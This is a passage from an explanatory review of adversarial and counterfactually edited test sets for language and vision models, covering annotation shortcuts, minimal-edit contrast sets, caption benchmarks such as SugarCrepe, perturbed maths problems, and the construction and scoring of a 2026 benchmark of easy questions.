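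The table shows how many questions began with each word in three sets of 1,130 questions. The middle column covers a random sample of the questions written with BERT in the loop, whether or not BERT answered them correctly.

| First word | No model | BERT in the loop | BERT in the loop, only questions that fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |

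Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates and people, and that workers noticed and stopped asking them. Keeping only the questions BERT got wrong then removed half of the remaining "when" questions. Because of one model's strengths, a test made from the questions that were left would contain a third as many "when" questions as an ordinary test.

The study's main experiment was about training, so it is only indirect evidence about tests. RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher on AdversarialQA when trained on the questions that fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. But when Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, the ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them. One would expect this if the questions that fool a model cover a narrow part of the task.

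As a remedy, Kaushik and colleagues propose giving workers a question to edit, much as Ettinger and colleagues gave their breakers sentences to change. Potts and colleagues had already tried something similar for sentiment, with some workers editing a real sentence from an online review to fool the classifier and others writing sentences from scratch. The edited sentences were longer, had a more varied vocabulary and were more like real reviews. People who started from scratch relied on a few tricks, such as reporting somebody else's opinion and then denying it. Potts and colleagues stopped asking workers to write from scratch and kept the sentences written that way out of the test set.

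Starting from a real sentence didn't keep the edits small, though. Some workers changed a few words, but many replaced most of the sentence. The instructions would have to set a limit, such as changing only one word, and that would make it harder to fool the model. Even without a limit, only about 19% of the second-round sentences fooled it.

### The case for many rounds

One or two rounds may be too few to judge the method. If developers retrain the model after every round, old tricks stop working and annotators have to find new ones, so the items should gradually cover more of the task. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, using only ten passages to keep it affordable. Workers wrote 550 hypotheses per round in each of three conditions: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model retrained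 after every round.

Wallace and colleagues then trained a new model on the items from each condition and tested it on about 1,000 items that researchers had written for the same passages. For the first four rounds, the items written with no model gave the best results. By the twentieth, the model trained on items from the retrained-model condition was ahead, with 26% fewer errors than the one trained on items written with no model. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

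A further test with ALBERT, rather than the RoBERTa model used in the loop, also weakens the objection that such items only capture one model's quirks. ALBERT reached 85.8% after training on the items from the retrained-model condition and 83.1% after training on those written with no model, so the workers must have found some weaknesses that the two models share. On outside datasets, however, the choice of training items made little difference.

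Wallace and colleagues' results are also about training, and they don't show that items which fooled a model make a fair test. The researchers wrote the items for their own test without a model in the loop.

### Do the items stay hard for later models?

Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an Adversarial NLI item at about $1, compared with $0.64 for MultiNLI and $0.50 for SNLI. They argue that the extra cost could be worthwhile if the items last longer as a test. They concede that nobody can put a future model in the loop, and suggest using several different models at once as the best substitute.

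The first round of Adversarial NLI didn't stay hard for long. BERT scored 0% on it, but RoBERTa, trained on the same data and no adversarial items, scored 47.6%. The later rounds stayed hard for longer. Phang and colleagues found that most models not trained on those rounds still scored near chance, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, did better.

In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the final classifier caught most of the edits that had fooled earlier versions, but edits that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often. An old set of failures can therefore make a new model look safer than it is, especially if developers have trained the model on similar failures. A new search may still find more failures within half an hour.

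*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdvScore, a measure of how long such datasets stay adversarial. It compares how well people and models do on the same items and identifies poor items. The team used 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten language models to track progress from 2020 to 2024. The human responses are needed because an item that people also fail may just be a bad question.

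No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tracked how a model's successors do on items chosen to be hard for that model, but researchers still choose items this way. Kelly and colleagues at Google built the questions for *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) from ones that some model had already got wrong. The test is easy for people and is separate from the much harder Humanity's Last Exam.

### Finding failures and counting them

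Ziegler and colleagues also tested their four classifiers on 100,033 snippets that nobody had edited to fool them, of which 2,447 were injurious. Each classifier missed only two or three. Random sampling found one missed injury per 33,000 to 50,000 snippets, while a contractor with the tool could produce one in under half an hour. The comparison is rough because the classifiers used a very strict cut-off in the random test and also blocked about a quarter of the harmless snippets.

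Model feedback is far more efficient for finding failures. The random test couldn't separate the best classifier from the worst, because the difference between two misses and three isn't statistically significant. But a set of successful edits can't show how common the failures are. Every classifier fails all the edits chosen because they fooled it, even a classifier that misses about 0.1% of injuries in ordinary text.

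Even when unsuccessful attempts are counted, the share of attempts that fool a model isn't its failure rate, because that share depends on the annotators' skill, how many attempts they get and what they earn for a success. The linguists on Dynabench went from fooling the model on none of their questions to fooling it on 61%, though the model hadn't changed.

Search times can still give a fair comparison between models if people attack each model separately. Ziegler and colleagues assigned each contractor a random classifier each working day, without saying which. The contractors spent about the same total time attacking each classifier, so the team could compare the time per error. This method avoids testing one model on another's failures, but researchers have to repeat the search for every new model.

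If a test set will be used to measure a drop in accuracy or rank several models, editors should work without seeing any model's answers, and the team should keep every valid edit, including those that all the models answer correctly. A practice session with a model could help editors think of kinds of change to include. But they may then favour edits that target that model's weak points even after its answers are hidden, so the practice model should not be one the team plans to compare.

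## Can the edits create shortcuts of their own?

The habits of editors can leave new annotation artifacts in the edited items, even if the editors never see a model's answers. Including each original alongside its edited version should prevent this. Suppose a negative film review contains the word "horror", and an editor makes the review positive without changing that word. "Horror" now occurs in one negative review and one positive one, so it doesn't help a model trained on both to predict the verdict.

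Kaushik and colleagues used their crowd edits of IMDb and SNLI in this way. Researchers call such a training set, in which answer-changing edits accompany their originals, *counterfactually augmented data*. For film reviews, the team trained the same models on 1,707 originals, on the revised versions, and on both together:

| Model | Trained on | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revised reviews |
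|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Originals | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| Support vector machine | Revised | 58.3 | 91.2 |
| Support vector machine | Both | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| BERT | Originals | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| BERT | Revised | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| BERT | Both | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The support vector machine, which uses only the words a review contains, did no better than guessing when trained on original reviews and tested on revised ones. It must have relied partly on words that the workers left unchanged. Those words carry some information, since the classifier still got 57.8% of complete reviews right after training on reviews with the edited passages deleted.

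The second row is more worrying for anyone making a test set. A classifier trained on revised reviews did poorly on original ones but scored 91.2% on other revised reviews, compared with 80.0% for a classifier trained and tested on originals. The edits had made the reviews easier to classify by their words, probably because workers reused a small set of words. When they turned a negative review positive, they most often inserted "great", "good" and "best". BERT could also tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

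Training on both versions closed most of the gap. The larger number of reviews wasn't the reason, since the support vector machine still scored only 54.3% on revised reviews when trained on 3,400 originals alone. Training on both versions also helped with reviews from other sources. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 85.1% after training on the mixture and 80.0% after training on the same number of originals.

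### An average that hides two patterns

Kaushik and colleagues also trained a partial-input baseline on the hypotheses of SNLI's full training set and ran it on the edited items:

| Test items | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone |
|---|---|
| Originals | 69.0 |
| Premise edited | 15.4 |
| Hypothesis edited | 53.2 |
| All edited items together | 34.3 |

The last row averages two opposite effects that cancel almost exactly, so the baseline's closeness to the score for always giving the most common answer, about 34.6%, does not show that the edited items are free of shortcuts. When workers edited the premise, the old hypothesis stayed and its correct answer changed, so the old cues pointed to the wrong answer and the baseline fell far below chance. When workers rewrote the hypothesis, they brought the old cues back, and the baseline got more than half of the items right.

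The words that workers often inserted fit this account. When they rewrote a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction, they often inserted "no", an artifact already in SNLI, which strengthened an existing shortcut. When they rewrote a premise to turn a contradiction into an entailment, they often inserted "sleeping", presumably because the hypothesis already had somebody asleep. Those edits break the shortcut that links "sleeping" in a hypothesis to contradiction.

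### When does an edit remove a pattern?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the answer. With two possible answers, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ.

The assumption that no single word should predict a label is very strong. "Amazing" is more common in favourable reviews, and a program that only has to sort reviews should use that. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue that a test of language understanding shouldn't reward relying on the word alone, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" also appears in sarcasm and after "not".

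They model a writer's bias as a habit of discarding items. In the items the writer thinks of, a word appears equally often with both answers. But when it appears with the less expected answer, the writer discards the item with probability r and thinks of another. Of the kept items that contain the word, a fraction 1/(2 − r) have the expected answer, which is two thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't bring that fraction closer to a half.

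To find such words, they use a standard test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of its items have a given answer, while p₀ is the share expected without any bias, then:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

If "delightful" occurs in 100 reviews and 60 are positive, z is 0.1 / 0.05, or 2. If it occurs in 400 reviews and 240 are positive, the share is the same but z is 4. The measure that Gururangan and colleagues used in 2018 would be the same in both cases. With about 28,000 different words to test in SNLI, the strict threshold that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues chose is a z of about 5. Very ordinary words exceed it, including "for" and "to" in neutral items and "there" and "near" in entailments. Models learn these slight associations too. Given only a single word, a model trained on SNLI assigned the associated answer a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the words with the strongest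 statistical link than for those with the weakest.

Now suppose "delightful" occurs in 100 reviews, of which 80 are positive, and editors change other words but leave that one in place:

| Answers that the edits reverse | Positive among the 100 edits | Positive among all 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 160 |
| Half | 50 | 130 |
| All | 20 | 100 |

If q is the share of positive originals and s is the share of answers reversed, the positive share among the edited items differs from a half by (q − 0.5)(1 − 2s). Reversing half of the answers therefore balances the edited items. Reversing all of them leaves an equally large imbalance in the opposite direction, which balances the set only when the edited items are combined with their originals. So the right proportion depends on whether a team will use the edited items alone or together with their originals.

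The published result also allows for edits that add or delete the word itself. If the original examples are biased, the only practical way to get unbiased edits under this result is to reverse the answer about half the time for each word. The proof assumes that the choice of words to edit is independent of whether the answer changes. Human editors don't work this way, since someone reversing a "delightful" review will usually start by deleting "delightful". Gardner, Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the result as a guideline.

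Results for two of the 2020 contrast sets match the guideline's prediction. In BoolQ, the answer had changed in 43% of the edited questions containing a typical word, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable link to an answer. In IMDb, every edit reversed the answer, and words were as strongly linked to answers in the edited reviews as in the originals. The same test may partly explain why the parser seemed to have a fixed preference for each combination of verb and preposition, since many of the combinations in its contrast set lean clearly, or almost clearly, towards one attachment in the training data.

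### Training on edits: mostly disappointing

If pairing removed shortcuts, models trained on pairs should do better on unfamiliar data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) tested this with RoBERTa and the SNLI edits. It compared three training sets: 1,700 originals, the same originals plus their edited versions (8,300 items in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI items.

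On MultiNLI, adding the edits helped, but adding ordinary items helped at least as much. On one set of trick items, the model trained with the edits did worse than the model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. These items have "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the old link between negation and contradiction. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. They see no obvious value in crowd edits as training data if an edit takes as long to write as a new item, but they still recommend edits for testing.

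Joshi and He attribute the failure to the features that editors leave unchanged. Suppose the hypothesis is that two children are eating, and an editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The editor could also have changed "two" to "three", but didn't. Only the verb differs in the resulting pair, so a model can learn to rely on verbs and ignore numbers. The edits give the model no way to distinguish a genuine clue that editors never change from an accidental one. They prove that, in a simple linear model, training on edits gives a larger error than training without them if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

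They checked this on real edits by training RoBERTa on 1,400 items at a time, half originals and half edits of a single type:

| Training items | Tested on word replacements | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI items | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on word replacements or on insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit and lowered it on the other two types in the table, though training on insertions did help with deletions. Training on replacements of a short phrase, a much broader category, instead raised accuracy on word replacements and insertions by one or two points but slightly lowered it on other phrase replacements. Adding more types of edit raised accuracy on MultiNLI when the number of items was held fixed. Collecting more edits of the usual mixture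 helped much less, and beyond about 2,000 items ordinary SNLI data worked better. Similarly, Howard and colleagues found that their larger and freer rewrites of film reviews sometimes made better training data than human minimal edits.

Joshi and He also confirmed Huang and colleagues' suspicion that including the edits raised the share of contradictions among hypotheses containing a negation, and the share of entailments among hypotheses whose words nearly all appear in the premise. On MultiNLI items that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, the model trained with edits scored 55.7%, while one trained on the same number of unedited items scored 63.3%.

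Edited examples can make a good test set even if they are poor training data, but the edits can introduce shortcuts of their own. For example, if editors mostly create contradictions by adding "no", a model that treats "no" as a sign of contradiction will pass the edited items by using the kind of shortcut the test was meant to expose.

### "The grass is eating the horse"

Picture captions provide the worst known case. Many tests show a model a photograph with a true caption and an altered one, and ask which is true. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, gave ten such tasks to two models that never saw the photographs. One scores how plausible a statement is and the other how grammatical it is, and each simply chose the higher-scoring caption. For comparison, the team ran 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that measures how well a picture and a caption match. Here are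 five of the ten tasks:

| Task | Better text-only model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| ARO, word order | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7 | 77.0 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5 | 87.9 |

A text-only model did best on nine of the ten. It could pick out the altered captions from their wording because programs had replaced, swapped or shuffled words without regard to sense. Besides the grass eating the horse, the altered captions included olives and grapes "inside a plate" and some sentences that weren't English.

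Hsieh and colleagues then made a replacement, SugarCrepe, in three stages:

1. ChatGPT wrote the false captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible.
2. People compared each one with its photograph and removed any that happened to be true.
3. A program balanced what remained. For each item it calculated how far the true caption beat the false one on plausibility and on grammar. For every item with a given pair of gaps, it kept one with the opposite gaps and discarded the surplus.

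The third stage guarantees that neither score predicts the answer, so both text-only models fell to about 50% on the 7,512 items. Hsieh and colleagues left out negation because "no" or "not" would identify the false caption.

The new test also showed that some earlier progress had been overstated. Developers had been training CLIP on altered captions to improve it. On test captions with swapped words, this training raised accuracy from 68.8% to 94.5% for the old program-made captions but only from 70.8% to 76.2% for SugarCrepe's, where people score 99.5%. Most of the earlier gain probably came from learning to recognize program-made captions.

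### SugarCrepe fails an audit

Two years later, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 tests of this kind, SugarCrepe among them. They trained a captioning model, trained it further on the collection that supplied SugarCrepe's true captions, and then withheld the photographs. It averaged 82.4%, against 72.9% for a standard CLIP model that could see them. *Where Compositionality Hides* tried something cruder and chose between captions by length alone:

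| How the false caption differs | CLIP, with photograph | Captioning model, without photograph | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object added | 77.2 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| Attribute added | 68.2 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Object replaced | 90.9 | 71.6 | 55.0 |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Relation replaced | 69.2 | 81.6 | 54.2 |
| Objects swapped | 61.4 | 74.4 | 52.4 |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0 | 78.4 | 51.1 |

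Length completely explains the results in the first two rows, because adding something makes a caption longer, so the shorter caption is the true one. Length explains almost nothing in the other rows. There the captioning model must be relying on some other difference, most likely that people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones.

The balancing stage missed this because it only removed what two models could detect. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used for balancing averages 52.7% on SugarCrepe. Two closely related models average about 68%, and a different language model reaches 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that filtering with one model isn't enough. They recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, offering several of each, and scoring pictures and captions in groups.

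Yet *Whispers from the Neighbors* (October 2026) treats SugarCrepe as sound and as the exception among these tests. In the paper, GPT-2 chose the caption to which it assigned the higher probability, without the photograph. It scored 97% to 98% on ARO's word-order tasks but 44.4% on SugarCrepe. A low score from one text-only model doesn't settle the matter, since the captioning model scored 82.4%.

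A score well below chance can also indicate a shortcut. When Udandarao and colleagues had the language model LLaMA choose the caption with the higher average probability per word, it was right on only 16.3% of the items with an added object. Choosing the caption with the lower average probability would therefore be right on 83.7% of them.

### When the word list gives the game away

Word substitution can have the same faults. Suppose a team replaces nouns in captions with words from a list of 50, such as "ferret", and uses every result as a false caption. The word "ferret" then signals that a caption is false. A model can learn this signal if it trains on any part of the set. Even without that training, it may choose the true caption only because the original noun is more common than "ferret".

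In Iconary the list can't reveal the answer so directly, since the phrase is the answer. But every edited phrase contains an unseen word, so boosting rare words pushed the Guesser in a useful direction on all of them. A test that mixed original and edited phrases would show whether a program can detect when an unusual word is needed.

Annotators who reuse a favourite swap make shortcuts more likely, and statistical tests are poor at detecting them. In a set of 1,000 items with 50 new words, each word occurs about 20 times. At a 5% significance level corrected for 50 separate tests, a word would need the same answer in at least 18 of its 20 items to count as significant. Setting a cap in advance is easier, for instance ten uses per word, with five for each answer. The cap should cover kinds of change as well as words, or "no", "never" and "nobody" will each stay within the limit while negation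 still predicts the answer.

Programs that make the edits leave cruder traces. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a study of omissions in summaries, ran an automatic check on its 80 edited pairs and found construction defects in 12. In some, the program had replaced letters inside a longer word. In others, it had changed a statement but missed a second copy elsewhere in the text. Another 16 pairs needed human review. The study's main result still held without the 12 defective pairs.

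### What to check before release

A partial-input baseline is the obvious starting point, but it has to test each type of edit separately, or opposite patterns may cancel as they did in SNLI. It works best when it can train on the edited items themselves. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends doing this with the pictures removed, and scores each question by how guessable it is. The designer can then rewrite the question, vary the answers or accept the risk. In one video test, over half of the answers to counting questions were "2", a habit DROP's writers also had. If the baseline trains on some edited items and answers others, all the edits of one original belong in the same split.

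Where training isn't practical, a team can run existing models twice, once normally and once with the pictures removed and the text unchanged, as *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) does. Some new tests already report such results, including *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning on which a text-only check scored exactly 50%.

A partial-input baseline is inconclusive whether it fails or succeeds. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that a baseline can fail while an easy pattern remains in the full item. In one group of its examples, the premise contains "camera", the hypothesis has a child crying, and the answer is always contradiction. A model that saw only one of the two sentences could miss that combination. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a baseline's success proves that a cue exists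 but not that any model uses it.

One can test whether a model uses a cue by editing only that cue. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of medical questions with images, used GPT-5.4 to propose minimal edits to items in which the correct option stood out, including 306 in which it was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. The edits had to keep the same correct answer. Each model answered every original and edited item 20 times. If a model's accuracy falls on the edited items, the cue was probably helping it.

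Every original and its edit are worth scoring for plausibility with several unrelated models. The aim should be to match SugarCrepe's balance, where the edit is more natural about as often as the original is.

Another safeguard is to edit some items without changing the answer, so that any detectable editing style appears with both answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applied this idea to pictures. Its image editor removed an object from each of 500 photographs, and separately reproduced all 500 with instructions to change nothing. The reproductions shifted the tested model's answers much less than the removals did, so traces of the editing alone can't explain the effect of removing objects.

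For captions, the equivalent is a second true caption in different words. SugarCrepe++, a later version of SugarCrepe, requires a model to rank both true captions above the false one. According to *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), models trained on altered captions lose substantial accuracy under this rule. Swapping words in both directions serves a similar purpose, but it isn't possible for words that never occur in the originals. Each of those words needs one edit that makes the item true and another that makes it false.

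Repairs need checking too. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three language models used a list of detected flaws to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%. But 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw, according to the automatic checker, which makes mistakes.

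## Do small edits still expose failures in the models of 2026?

Developers train current general-purpose models on much of the public web, and rarely on the training set of a test like SNLI. Many older tests appear on the web with their answers, so a model can score well by remembering the answers. Small edits help detect this, because a remembered answer is wrong once an edit changes the correct one.

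### Changing the numbers, then the method

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths questions. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. Every version of a question takes the same steps to solve.

Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the 100 originals than on a typical set of new versions. The originals may have leaked into the training data, or they may just have slightly easier numbers, which would produce the same pattern in nearly every model because all 25 answered the same originals. The differences between models are better evidence of leakage. GPT-4o's score barely fell, while the scores of Gemma 2 9B and several other small models fell noticeably more.

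Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't change the answer lowered scores far more, by as much as 65%.

A model that has memorised the method for a question, and not only its answer, can still handle new numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two kinds of edit. Twelve PhD students wrote two edited versions of each of 279 problems, chosen from the hardest in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Each edit had to be small and change the answer. The original method still works after a "simple" edit but fails after a "hard" one.

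In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give presentations. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. Changing ten people to eleven would be a simple edit, because the same method still works and gives 1/15. In the hard edit, the three present in a set order, and the problem asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the one in the middle must also present second. This is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the other ten, it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

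| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The drops in the last column overstate the role of memorisation, because the hard edits were designed to require more difficult mathematics. Huang and colleagues also read 20 of o1-mini's failures on problems it could solve in an easier version, and attributed 40% of them to memorised methods or assumptions that no longer applied. With only 20 cases, the true share could be from about 22% to 61%.

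The simple edits showed that one small mathematics model, MetaMath-13B, had plainly memorised its training problems. Of the 279 original problems, 164 came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. The model scored 32.3% on the original training problems but only 7.3% after simple edits to them. On the test problems, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after.

Huang and colleagues later opened a leaderboard that includes reasoning models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The leading models of late 2026 can probably solve harder versions of high-school problems, since AI has already helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. If small edits still expose failures in these models, the cause is probably not a lack of mathematical ability.

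### How Google built a test of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably a model answers several versions of each question, using questions that are easy for most people. The questions cover 20 basic skills, including counting objects in a picture, sorting a list and following a formatting rule. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, built the test between May and July 2026 and published it in November.

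1. **Seeds.** They wrote 321 new questions, called seeds. At least one of five models had to get each seed wrong at least once in four attempts. A seed also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and embarrassing for a leading model to fail.
2. **Variants.** They made four edited versions of each seed by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout or features of a picture. The skill and difficulty were supposed to stay the same, though the answer could change. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. Six seeds dropped out because the team couldn't produce four such variants, which left 315 families of five questions.
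3. **Human solving.** Four people answered each seed with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Kelly and colleagues removed the 64 families whose seed fewer than three people had solved.
4. **Audit.** They checked the remaining 251 families and removed 115. In these, the seed or at least two of the variants were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key, caused grading problems or had changed the task.
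5. **Trimming.** They dropped one variant from each of the 136 remaining families, choosing a flawed one if there was one and otherwise the one that models found easiest. The final test has 544 questions.

The audit removed 46% of the families it examined, even though people had already solved every seed. Choosing questions that models fail probably contributed. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the faulty question easily passes the filter. The people in the third step answered only the seeds, and nobody outside the team tested whether the variants, which make up three quarters of the final test, were equally easy for humans.

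Some of the variants go well beyond a minimal edit. In one published seed, the model sees a picture of coloured writing and has to name the colour of the second letter in every word. The variants cover the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase and the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard. The picture, the wording and the rule all change, so it's unclear which change caused a failure on any one variant.

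### Sixteen correct answers

Kelly and colleagues ran each model six times on every question. They used these runs to calculate *family pass^4*, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. This is stricter than contrast consistency, which requires only one correct answer to each item.

If a model gets *c* of its six runs on a question right, the probability that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is:

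pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from the *c* correct ones. The result is 1 for six correct runs, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and zero for three or fewer. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 runs on a family is right 96% of the time, but its family pass^4 is 33%.

These are the results for 8 of the 18 models in the main comparison, each at its highest tested reasoning effort:

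| Model | Single tries | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

The first five models average 85.8% on family pass^4, and their single-try scores are within about two points of each other. The 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's family score is about ±4 points, and the intervals for the other four are wider.

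Family pass^4 can fall because a model answers the same question differently from run to run, or because it always fails a particular question. Across the models, Kelly and colleagues found that each cause accounts for roughly half of the shortfall. For GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all of the shortfall comes from questions it consistently fails. The model has a 97.9% chance of solving a question at least once in four runs and a 97.5% chance of solving it all four times. It therefore fails about 11 of the 544 questions almost every time and almost always solves the rest.

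Any faulty questions would make up a larger share of the strongest models' errors, because those models make few genuine ones. Three faulty variants in different families would account for more than two points of GPT-6.2 Astra's 7.6-point shortfall. Claude Fable 5.2, used as a reviewer, classed about 3% of the wrong answers from all 18 models as possibly defensible.

People would not score 100% either. On the seeds in the final test, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, and their errors were usually slips rather than misunderstandings of the question. Someone who made independent errors at that rate would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. The test therefore requires more reliability from a model than an unaided person would show, though that may be reasonable for software that runs the same task thousands of times.

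### What the variants add

Seeds and variants were about equally hard. For the 12 best models, pass^4 on the two differed by at most 4.5 points, and the seed was the most-failed question in about a quarter of the families with failures, as expected by chance. In GSM-Symbolic, a similar result would have been evidence against memorisation. Here the seeds were as new as the variants, so there was no older version for models to have memorised. Kelly and colleagues had also selected both because models failed them. The usual drop from original to edited items therefore means little in this test.

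Failing one question only weakly predicted failing another in the same family. If a model's failures on the four questions in a family were independent, its family pass^4 would equal its single-question pass^4 raised to the fourth power. For Gemini 4 Carbon, this predicts 77.4%, and the actual figure was 80.5%. The gap was between 1.9 and 7.8 points for all 12 of the best models. Of the families where each of these models had any failures, between 61% and 85% had failures on only one of the four questions.

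A model that couldn't count objects at all would fail all four versions of a counting question, so most of these failures must have another cause, such as one picture in which the objects overlap. Different models tended to fail the same version. In families where at least three models failed, the version failed most often accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with 43% if each model had failed on a random version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

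Such a variant may be harder than its editor intended, or its answer key may be wrong. This family had passed the audit, but human answers to the variant would be much better evidence than the audit. If people also did worse on the variant than on the seed, the edit had raised the difficulty.

Results in the same family were only weakly correlated (0.09 to 0.20), which also made it worthwhile to write several versions. By the usual correction for grouped items, 544 questions with correlations like these give about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. In De Silva and colleagues' maintenance test, the correlation was about 0.9, so extra versions added almost no information.

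### Mostly a problem with pictures

Claude Fable 5.2 also sorted the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% to misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon sorted the answers independently and chose the same cause in 84% of cases. In 173 of 303 counting failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

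In 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. MATH-Perturb's hard edits were meant to expose this fault, which still occurs but explains far fewer of the wrong answers than poor vision does. Most of the questions aren't riddles, so the 8% doesn't measure how often models are fooled by altered riddles.

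Edits to text still cause failures when a model does little reasoning before it answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 98.3% at its highest effort setting to 57.2% at low effort, while on vision tasks it fell only from 90.2% to 83.7%. Gemini 4 Carbon showed the same pattern, falling from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A published score for edited text is therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting.

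Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, found something similar with a much simpler edit. They added one polite, insulting or unrelated word (such as "giraffe") to the end of each question, which left the correct answer unchanged. When seven mostly small models had to answer in a single token (a word or part of one), unrelated words lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 45.9% and GPT-5-nano's from 64.7% to 60.3%. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The single-token results are better evidence of how models perform when they can't work through a question first than of how they perform in normal use.

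### What selection does to the scores

Every question in Humanity's First Exam is there partly because some model failed it, so the scores exaggerate how often small changes make models fail in general. Suppose editors write 1,000 variants, the selection panel answers 700 of them perfectly, and the editors keep the other 300. If a newer model fails 12 variants, all among those 300, it fails 1.2% of the variants written but 4% of those kept. In the final trimming, Kelly and colleagues often removed the easiest variant too, which lowered scores further.

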